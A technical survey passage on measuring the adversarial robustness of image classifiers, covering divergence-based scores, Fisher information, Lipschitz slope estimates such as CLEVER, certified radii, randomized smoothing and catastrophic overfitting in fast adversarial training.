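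Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, brought the idea to adversarial robustness with TRADES. They split the robust error into natural error, from images the model gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error, from images it gets right but which lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the five-image example at 8/255, the natural error is 1/5 (image D) and the boundary error 2/5 (B and E), which add up to a robust error of 3/5. Neither error is differentiable, so TRADES minimises a smooth substitute for each:

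CE(y, p(x)) + β · max KL(p(x)‖p(x′)),

where CE is the cross-entropy, β is the penalty weight, and x′ ranges over all images within the radius. In practice, a few steps of PGD on the KL term stand in for the maximum.

Papers differ on the order of the divergence's arguments. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) puts the clean prediction first, as above, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed one first. For the image whose predicted class did not change, the two orders give 0.42 and 0.96 nats, so a reported divergence is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the order.

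The penalty also measures how far a prediction moves, not whether the predicted class becomes wrong. With β = 6, the image whose class changed contributes 0.36 + 6 × 0.19, or about 1.5, to the TRADES loss. The image whose class held contributes 0.02 + 6 × 0.42, or about 2.5, so TRADES puts more weight on the image whose class didn't change. This is reasonable for training, where steadier predictions are useful everywhere, but it makes a model's average penalty a poor estimate of its robust accuracy. The penalty can also fall because the model has begun to mask its gradients, as in the unstable TRADES runs.

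### A robustness score from the largest divergence

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, turn the worst-case divergence into an evaluation score,

ψ(x) = 1 / max KL(P(x)‖P(x + δ)),

and use gradient ascent to find the maximum. Higher scores mean more stable predictions. P is not the usual softmax output. To remove the effect of logit scale, they divide the logits by the largest absolute logit, add 1 to each, and divide by the total. For the cat image, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and finally probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Multiplying the logits by ten gives exactly the same result.

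The table shows their results for two CIFAR-10 architectures at a radius of 8/255. Both attacks ran for 30 steps, one with cross-entropy and the other with the CW loss.

| Network and training | Score | Accuracy, cross-entropy attack | Accuracy, CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, ordinary | 58.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNet, gradient regularisation | 86.5 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| ConvNet, adversarial | 182.6 | 39.6% | 38.7% |
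| ResNet-18, ordinary | 67.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, gradient regularisation | 77.8 | 18.7% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 162.7 | 44.3% | 43.1% |

Within each architecture, the score and the accuracies give the same ranking. The rankings differ between architectures, where the ConvNet has the higher score but the lower accuracy for both defences. This is weak support for the paper's claim that the score allows a uniform comparison of different structures. Scores from different datasets are even less comparable, since an undefended ImageNet network scores about 170,000.

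The score did detect two defences that mask their gradients. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with defensive distillation kept 72.3% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.0% under the CW attack. Its score was 60.5, close to the 58.3 of an undefended network. With gradient inhibition, accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.1% under the CW attack, and the score was 70.0. But the detection is probably due more to the normalisation than to the divergence. The normalisation bypasses the saturated softmax, much as the CW loss does. An evaluator who switches to the CW loss also detects the masking, and gets a usable robust accuracy as well.

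Yu and colleagues also multiplied and divided the final layer's weights and biases by 100, which leaves every decision unchanged. For the undefended ConvNet, a version of the score based on ordinary softmax probabilities fell from 0.96 to 0.012 after multiplication and rose to 1,678 after division. The normalised score stayed between 57.9 and 59.5.

The normalisation also has a weakness: adding the same constant to every logit changes P, even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If all three of the cat's logits rise by 10, P changes from (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) to (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), and the divergences computed from it shrink. Subtracting the mean logit before normalising would fix this. The score, like robust accuracy, is only an upper bound because gradient ascent can miss the true maximum.

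### The Fisher approximation

For very small perturbations, a formula can replace the search. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the pixels and expand ln pᵢ(x + δ) to second order. The divergence becomes

KL ≈ −δᵀ Σ pᵢ∇ln pᵢ − ½ δᵀ (Σ pᵢ∇²ln pᵢ) δ.

Since pᵢ∇ln pᵢ equals ∇pᵢ, the first sum is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. In the second sum, pᵢ∇²ln pᵢ equals ∇²pᵢ − pᵢ∇ln pᵢ∇ln pᵢᵀ, and the ∇²pᵢ terms also add up to zero. What remains is

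KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σ pᵢ ∇ln pᵢ ∇ln pᵢᵀ.

For a small perturbation δ, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The largest eigenvalue of F, λ, measures how sharply the divergence rises in the most sensitive direction, and the predicted maximum divergence within an ℓ2 radius of ε is ½λε². With λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, that is 0.1 nats. Power iteration finds this direction because the gradient of ½δᵀFδ is Fδ, so each step multiplies the current direction by F and brings it closer to the eigenvector for λ.

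Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose λ as a robustness measure that does not depend on any attack. For a CIFAR-10 image, F has 3,072 rows and columns, but its rank is at most ten, the number of classes, so λ can be computed from a ten-by-ten matrix with the same largest eigenvalue. They average λ and, separately, 1/λ over 500 images. The table gives both averages for four CIFAR-10 networks that they trained on examples from a CW attack, along with the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the network to misclassify. PGD ran for 20 steps at 8/255.

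| Network | Mean λ | Mean 1/λ | CW attack success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the correlation with vulnerability as strong. VGG-16 is the most robust network by every measure, although their theoretical analysis, based on upper bounds for each architecture, had ranked it second from the bottom. Mean 1/λ ranks the networks exactly as the CW attack does, but mean λ ranks ViT-B/16 as the second most robust, whereas PGD succeeded on more images with it than with any other network. Four networks are too few to establish how strong the correlation is.

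Training a ResNet-18 on CW examples cut its mean λ by about two thirds, from 2.38 to 0.82, but PGD still broke 86.7% of its correctly classified images. The paper attributes PGD's success to the mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. An evaluator who looked only at λ would have expected a much more robust network. Computing λ is also slow, taking about three times as long as PGD on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18.

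### Failure under saturation

λ can also be small because the model is extremely confident. For a confident prediction with logit margin m, Zhang, Li and colleagues show that λ is approximately e^(−m)‖∇m‖². The exponential factor shrinks so quickly that a large margin can hide a steep slope. They interpret the small value as a sign of a stable and robust region, but this only holds very close to the image.

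A two-class logistic model shows how far off the approximation can be. Suppose the clean logit is 9.21, which gives the true class a probability of 0.9999, and an attack lowers the logit by 12. The second-order formula uses the clean probability p and predicts

½ p(1 − p) × 12² = ½ × 0.0001 × 144 ≈ 0.007 nats.

In fact the logit falls to −2.79 and the probability of the true class to 0.058. The true divergence is

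0.9999 ln(0.9999/0.058) + 0.0001 ln(0.0001/0.942) ≈ 2.85 nats,

about 400 times the prediction. The class has changed, though a divergence of 0.007 nats would have been far too small for that, since the flip threshold here is 0.5.

Saturation also explains the enormous mean of 1/λ for VGG-16. If one image has λ = 0.18 and another 0.000005, the mean of λ is about 0.09 and the mean of 1/λ is about 100,000. The second image determines almost all of the latter mean, yet it may be just as easy to attack as the first. A median, or a histogram of λ on a logarithmic scale, would show this.

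Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the approximation error at 8/255 and found values between 0.00003 and 0.0017 nats, which they consider negligible. Their figure for ResNet-18 is 0.0007 nats, which is small only if the divergence itself is much larger. For a perturbation that moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random, the formula predicts an average divergence of ½(8/255)² times the sum of F's eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue of 0.77 makes up nearly all of that sum, the average is about 0.0004 nats, which is less than the error. Comparing the approximation with the divergence that PGD reaches at the same radius is a more useful check.

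### Temperature

Dividing all logits by a positive temperature T changes the divergence but not the predicted classes. The table shows the divergence at three temperatures for the image whose class changed.

| Temperature | KL(p‖q) | Flip threshold, g²/2 | KL ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 1.8 |

At T = 10 the prediction looks about a hundred times more stable, but the attack succeeds exactly as before. Once T is large, the divergence falls in proportion to 1/T², though it can rise first. Suppose an attack lowers the logit of a two-class model from 20 to 10. At T = 1, the predicted probability is almost exactly 1 both before and after the attack, and the divergence is 0.00005 nats. At T = 5, the logits become 4 and 2, and the divergence rises to 0.07 nats. It eventually falls at higher temperatures.

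A model can therefore score well on raw divergence by being very unsure of everything, or by being so confident that its probabilities have saturated. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found a case of the first kind when they trained the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network for only 50 steps. The network reached 79.3% accuracy, but its average confidence was 25.5%, and mild changes to the images hardly moved its probabilities. Its consistency score was 0.945 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.955 for the fully trained version.

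To compare models, the evaluator should first divide each model's logits by the median size of its clean margins, as for the margin plot. Dividing each divergence by the image's flip threshold also helps. In the table, this ratio stays between 1.5 and 1.8 while the divergence changes by a factor of 100.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

Averaging the divergence over random noise needs no gradients, so it is useful for a model that may be masking them. But random noise almost never points in a damaging direction, which is also why random sampling misses so many adversarial examples. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so its typical cosine with any one of them is 1/√d, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image.

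The effect on the divergence is even greater, because the Fisher approximation depends on the square of the overlap. If one direction accounts for nearly all of a model's sensitivity, random noise causes on average 1/3,072 as much divergence as a worst-case perturbation of the same length. If the worst-case divergence were 0.3 nats, random noise would cause about 0.0001 nats on average.

Zhang, Li and colleagues estimated λ without gradients by measuring how the outputs change along random directions. This gave 0.0056 on a set of chest X-rays, compared with 5.95 using gradients, and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.73. They point out that both methods rank the two datasets in the same order, but the gradient-free estimates are too low, by factors of about 1,000 and 230, to indicate the worst case.

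In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how often random noise reveals a known vulnerability. They first ran a gradient-based attack on each image and recorded the ℓ2 length of the smallest adversarial perturbation they found. They then tested each vulnerable image with 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that length, and counted the vulnerability as detected if any of them changed the predicted class. The first three rows are medians over networks that each separate two classes.

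| Test images | Vulnerable to the gradient attack | Detected at 2× | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Testing the CIFAR-10 networks with 2,000 random perturbations per image, each up to twice as long as a successful attack, would have revealed almost nothing wrong with them. At ten times the length, detection was rarest on ImageNet, whose images are much larger, in line with the 1/√d rule. Sutton and colleagues prove that for an image near a locally flat boundary, the chance that random noise crosses it falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. The 40.6% detection rate at ten times the length is far higher than a flat boundary would allow on CIFAR-10.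 With a flat boundary, a perturbation of that length would need an overlap of at least 0.1, more than five times the typical value, and 2,000 attempts would almost never produce one. Real boundaries must therefore curve or surround the image from several sides at that distance.

Training on random noise didn't help much either. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, even large noise left the networks about as vulnerable to attack and considerably less accurate.

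Average divergence is still the right measure when the threat is ordinary image degradation rather than an attacker. Khazem added a margin penalty and the KL divergence under noise and blur to the training loss of a ResNet-50. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 39.9% to 43.5%, and on clean images from 87.6% to 91.1%. The corruptions overlap with the noise and blur used in training, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

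### When consistency tells more than confidence

Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction's stability under mild image changes adds anything to the model's own confidence as a sign that the prediction can be trusted. They applied six changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur, and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages the share of changes that keep the predicted class with one minus the average shift in the top probability. They judged each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

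On clean images, consistency did worse than confidence. Across 16 pairings of convolutional network and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for the largest softmax probability, and consistency took 8 to 15 times as much computation. An inequality explains why consistency did worse. A change to the image can flip the class only if the clean logit margin is at most √2 times the ℓ2 length of the resulting change in the logits. The Pinsker argument is the counterpart for probabilities. Whether the class flips therefore depends on the margin, which the clean output already provides, and on how far the logits move. Among images with similar margins, how far the logits moved separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

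Attacked images are different because the attack corrupts the classifier's confidence. Kalita and Singh ran 10-step PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks and tested which scores could distinguish clean images from attacked ones.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

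Confidence scores far below 0.5 because PGD makes the model more confident in the wrong class than it was in the right class before the attack. Blur, compression and similar changes partly undo the perturbation, so predictions move more on attacked images than on clean ones. Tracking the network's internal features instead of its output probabilities works best at all three radii.

An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it. With a strong penalty on instability, the attacked images at 4/255 became more stable than clean ones and the detection AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the class. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can fool the model or stay stable, but rarely both. But with a weaker penalty, 70% of the attacks succeeded and the AUROC still dropped from 0.81 to 0.67. They tried only one form of adaptive attack, so a better one might be more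 effective.

Consistency also helped on images with added noise, where models are also overconfident. It beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC on four kinds of noise. However, a detector that combined both signals gained almost nothing on noise unless its training data included labelled noisy images.

A model's predictions can be stable but wrong. On a balanced test set of retinal scans, a ResNet-18 had 62.9% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.930. It recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, deposits under the retina that were rare in its training data, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other predictions. Divergence only compares the model's predictions with each other, so evaluators have to report it alongside clean accuracy, preferably for each class.

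## Measuring slope, linearity and curvature near an image

A divergence measures how far a model's predictions move within a radius. The slope of the logits, meaning how fast they change as the image changes, can be more informative. An upper limit on the slope over a whole region, together with the logit margin, gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. Many published slope figures are estimates from a limited number of points, so they do not provide this guarantee.

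### From a slope to a safe radius

Take an image x that the network classifies correctly as class y. For each rival class j, let g_j = z_y − z_j be the gap between the two logits. The logit margin m is the smallest of these gaps. Suppose that within a distance R of the image, no gap changes by more than L per unit of distance from x. Then for any perturbation δ no longer than R,

g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L‖δ‖ ≥ m − L‖δ‖.

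The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m/L, so no other class can match the predicted class's score within that distance. The safe radius is the smaller of R and m/L. For example, if L = 5 holds only within a distance of 0.4, a margin of 3 guarantees a safe radius of 0.4, not m/L = 0.6.

Khazem gives this proof with one constant L for all rival classes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) allows a separate constant for each, which can give a larger radius. The class that limits the radius is then not always the runner-up. With logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, the gaps are 2 and 3. If the constant is 4 for the cat–dog gap and 10 for the cat–truck gap, the radii are 0.5 and 0.3, so truck sets the limit.

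For a differentiable network, L can be the largest dual norm of the gradient of g_j anywhere in the region. L has to bound how fast the gap between logits changes. If we know only that each logit changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gap can change by up to 2L over the same distance, and the safe radius halves.

### Sampled slopes and proved bounds

Finding the largest gradient in a region of thousands of dimensions is generally infeasible. An evaluator can instead sample gradients at many points and take the largest, or prove an upper bound from the network's weights. The largest sampled slope can't exceed the true maximum, so dividing the margin by it gives a radius that is too large or, at best, correct. Dividing by a proved upper bound gives a radius that is safe but often very small.

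Suppose an image has a margin of 3. The steepest slope among several thousand samples is 5, which suggests a safe radius of 3/5 = 0.6. A proved bound on the slope is 30, which certifies a radius of 3/30 = 0.1. An attack then changes the prediction with a perturbation of length 0.45.

The attack shows that the estimate of 0.6 is too high. The margin fell by 3 over a distance of 0.45, an average slope of about 6.7, so some points must be steeper than any in the sample. The attack is consistent with the certificate, and the true boundary distance lies between 0.1 and 0.45. A better attack could lower the upper end of that range and a tighter proof could raise the lower end, but more samples would not change either.

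### The empirical Lipschitz constant

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, search for the steepest slope instead of sampling it at random. Their empirical Lipschitz constant is

(1/n) Σ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖_∞,

where f is the vector of the model's outputs and x′ ranges over all images within ε of xᵢ. Ten steps of a PGD-like search look for the maximum. Because a search can miss the steepest direction, the result is still an underestimate. It is also an average over images, and it contains no margin.

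The table shows some of their results, with accuracy measured under 10-step PGD attacks at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 slope | CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD | Restricted ImageNet slope | Restricted ImageNet accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.7 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
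| Local-linearity regularisation | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that smoothness mostly goes with robustness, which holds at the extremes of the table but not in the middle. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same slope, but TRADES still classifies twice as many images correctly under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularisation has less than half the slope of TRADES with β = 1, but its robust accuracy is 18 points lower. More smoothing can also reduce robustness. With a small network on MNIST, raising β from 1 to 6 cut the slope from 9.7 to 2.9, while accuracy under PGD fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

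The same paper measures the distance between images of different classes, because no classifier could be both accurate and robust if they lay too close together. The smallest ℓ∞ distance between two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 0.212, nearly seven times the usual radius. The smallest distance is 0.737 on MNIST, where the radius is 0.1, and 0.180 on Restricted ImageNet. On SVHN it is 0.094, about three times the radius, after excluding three duplicate or very noisy examples.

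Yang and colleagues use this separation to construct a robust classifier. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes, which is 0.106 for CIFAR-10. Output i is the distance from the input to the nearest image of class i, divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the smallest output. At an image of class y, output y is 0 and every other output is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each output by less than 1, so output y stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the prediction doesn't change.

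The construction requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, so it proves only that a robust classifier exists. Learning one from examples may be far harder. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a family of tasks in which one tiny feature reveals the label and an arbitrary rule links the large features to the label. A linear classifier that reads the tiny feature is always right on clean inputs, but a very small perturbation erases that feature. Learning the rule for the large features takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with their number. With less data, any learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy on these two-class tasks, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each.

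### CLEVER and the staircase objection

Weng and colleagues propose CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score meant to correct the underestimate that comes from sampling. It relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in samples. If a quantity has a finite maximum, the largest values from many separate batches should follow a reverse Weibull distribution. The upper end point of the fitted distribution serves as an estimate of the maximum.

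1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image and compute the gradient of the gap between the predicted class and one rival at each.
2. Keep the largest gradient norm, and repeat for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its end point as L.
4. Divide the gap by L, and cap the result at R, which they set to 5.

This takes 512,000 gradients per image and rival class. An untargeted score repeats the process for every rival and takes the smallest result.

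The scores were compared with the ℓ2 distances found by a CW attack on ImageNet images, with a random target class for each image.

| Network | Mean CLEVER score | Mean attack distance | Images where the score exceeds the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |

A score meant as a lower bound should never exceed the distance of a successful attack. On Inception-v3, the score was too high for almost a quarter of the images, and those scores are wrong in the same way as the 0.6 in the example above. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. The problem doesn't show in the averages, because the mean score is below the mean attack distance for all three networks.

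*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes the more basic objection that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. Its counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary vulnerable network, rounding every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely affects the classifier's output. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, as it would be for a constant function, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

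CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a true staircase has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very narrow, steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. He adds that rounding in computer arithmetic can produce the same effect by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when it happens.

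Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in their follow-up, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturated softmax probabilities, and that its random sampling can escape a small flat region around the image. For components such as staircase functions, they use BPDA to approximate the missing derivative. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a DenseNet-121 and found that neither of two masking components inflated the score. With the runner-up class as the target, the mean score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when images were first reduced to three bits per colour, and 0.115 when they were first JPEG-compressed.

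The reply works for a component that the evaluator knows about and can bypass, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. His complaint about silent failures still applies, because a network can learn to mask its gradients without any suspicious component, as happens in some TRADES runs. BPDA also doesn't help with Inception-v3, where the score exceeded attack distances even though no masking defence was present.

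### Certified radii

A certificate needs a proven upper bound on the slope. The simplest bound is the product of every layer's maximum stretch factor, the most that layer can multiply a distance. For standard networks, this bound is too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can triple a distance, the bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and a margin of 3 certifies a radius of about 0.00005.

Each layer of a 1-Lipschitz network is built so that it can never increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. If the image moves by a distance d, the vector of logits moves by at most d. The gap between two logits shrinks most when one falls by d/√2 and the other rises by d/√2, which narrows it by √2·d. If the top logit leads the runner-up by a margin m, the certified radius is therefore m/√2. At 36/255, a common radius for these networks, an image needs a margin above 0.20.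 The certificate takes one forward pass to compute, but the constraint on the layers lowers clean accuracy and rules out existing pretrained models.

Randomized smoothing works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common classes under this noise, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

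(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. The guarantee covers the majority vote and says nothing about the original network's answer on a single image.

The probabilities are estimates, so a valid certificate must use a lower confidence bound on p₁. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the data support only p₁ ≥ 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 2.46σ, or 0.62 here. Prach and Lampert instead use the raw frequencies from 1,000 copies in the formula. They say this approximates robust performance, so their smoothing results are estimates rather than certificates.

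Prach and Lampert observe that certifiably robust networks still perform far worse than hoped, even on simple datasets with small radii. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggest that the main limit is the amount of training data. The 1-Lipschitz architectures could fit the training images robustly, but this robustness did not carry over to test images.

In October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* proposed a guarantee that is weaker but easier to provide, in which the system may refuse an attacked image instead of classifying it correctly. A successful attack starts with the wrong class scoring below the true class and ends with it scoring above. If the gap between the two scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attack of length ε leaves the wrong class less than Lε ahead. Refusing every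 input with a margin below Lε therefore catches every successful attack of length ε or less.

The detectors caught 100% of attacks with a formal certificate on a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, where the Lipschitz constant L is known. For a standard CIFAR-10 VGG16, L must be estimated locally. The detectors rejected every adversarial example in the tests, but only 62% to 82% met the conditions for a certificate, since the guarantee fails without warning if the estimate of L is too low.

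Detectors can wrongly reject clean images. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean images with the standard VGG16 and 32.2% after adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a smaller radius of 0.1, it rejected 3.6%, and detection was 9 to 20 times faster than randomized smoothing.

### Local-linearity error

Slope limits how fast the output can change. Linearity determines whether the gradient at the image predicts that change, and so whether a gradient attack can be trusted. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* measures it with the largest error of the linear prediction within the radius,

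γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|,

where ℓ is the loss and δ ranges over all permitted perturbations. By the triangle inequality, the loss can change by at most |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

For example, suppose the loss at an image is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of at most 0.3 within the radius, and γ is 0.1. The loss can't exceed 0.6 there, so the true class keeps a probability of at least e^(−0.6) = 0.55 and remains the prediction. If γ were 10, the bound would be 10.5, which is too loose to rule out a change in the prediction. In practice, γ is estimated by using 50 steps of PGD to search for the maximum. The search can miss the maximum and underestimate γ, so a bound computed from this estimate doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

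The paper measured γ in CIFAR-10 networks during adversarial training. When the training attack took only one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. The one-step and two-step networks had 0.0% accuracy under the strongest evaluation.

Training a network to have a low γ made it lose less accuracy under stronger attacks. Between the weakest and strongest attacks, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.8% with ordinary adversarial training and from 54.2% to 51.1% with the linearity penalty. The ranking under the weakest attack alone would therefore have been wrong. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of penalty but got only 22.1% accuracy under attack. Their network had higher clean accuracy, 91.4% against 86.8%, so they may have applied the penalty more weakly.

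*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses a different definition of "local linearity error", taken from earlier work. It is the mean squared difference between the loss at a weighted average of two random perturbations and the same weighted average of their losses. On 10,000 ImageNet validation images, adversarial training and gradient regularisation each lowered this error about a hundredfold. Because it is an average over random points, it can't be compared with a worst-case measure such as γ.

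### Gradient alignment and catastrophic overfitting

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure linearity through the direction of the gradient. Their gradient alignment is the average of

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where η is a random perturbation that moves each pixel value by anything between −ε and ε. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the region and is near 0 if the gradients at the two points are almost perpendicular. The length of the gradient has no effect on it.

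The measure was introduced to explain a failure of fast adversarial training, which saves computation by attacking the training images with FGSM instead of PGD. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the radius. During training, the gradient can abruptly start to vary within the radius. The network then resists FGSM but has no defence against PGD, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. This happened around epoch 23 when a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255.

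| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A simple curve shows how both accuracies can be correct. Suppose the loss is 0.2 + 8s − 8s², where s is the fraction of the radius that an attack has moved in the FGSM direction. The loss is 0.2 at the image, rises to 2.2 halfway, and is back at 0.2 at the edge. FGSM jumps straight to the edge, where the image is still classified correctly. PGD takes shorter steps and can stop near the peak, where the true class has a probability of only 0.11. At the edge, the linear prediction is too high by 8, and the slope has changed from +8 to −8. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a method for fast adversarial training, makes the general point that an FGSM step can overshoot like this only if the loss is strongly curved along the gradient.

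The curve also shows that gradient alignment can miss curvature that is confined to the FGSM direction. A random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image moves only about 1% of the way along that direction, because most of its pixel changes cancel. If the loss were curved in that direction alone, the gradients at random points would barely change and alignment would stay near 1. Alignment did collapse in the real network, so the loss must have become curved in many directions. Also comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at the FGSM point would detect curvature whether it lies in that one direction or in many.

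There is good evidence that the loss of linearity helps cause catastrophic overfitting. In a one-layer network with four filters, one filter had become an edge detector that amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In larger networks, adding a penalty on low alignment to FGSM training prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, although it made training about three times slower.

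Another common remedy, starting FGSM from a random point, works because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear prediction is more accurate over shorter distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 45.6% robust accuracy with random starts and 45.4% by instead shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, compared with 36.4% for the full step. At a radius of 10/255, training with random starts also collapsed.

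The warning sign of catastrophic overfitting is a sudden drop in alignment, along with FGSM accuracy that rises as PGD accuracy falls. A gradual decline in alignment is not a warning sign, since on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255 alignment fell slowly over the epochs and no catastrophic overfitting followed.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the event more closely by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack (not the same as gradient alignment) fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Finer measurements showed that this cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. None of Pan's once-per-epoch statistics gave a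 reliable warning.

A short PGD run would have missed the collapse. With three steps of 2/255, measured robust accuracy rose to 86% while the 10-step attack succeeded on most images. Three such steps from the clean image can't reach the edge of an 8/255 radius, but that was also true before the collapse, so it doesn't explain the rise.

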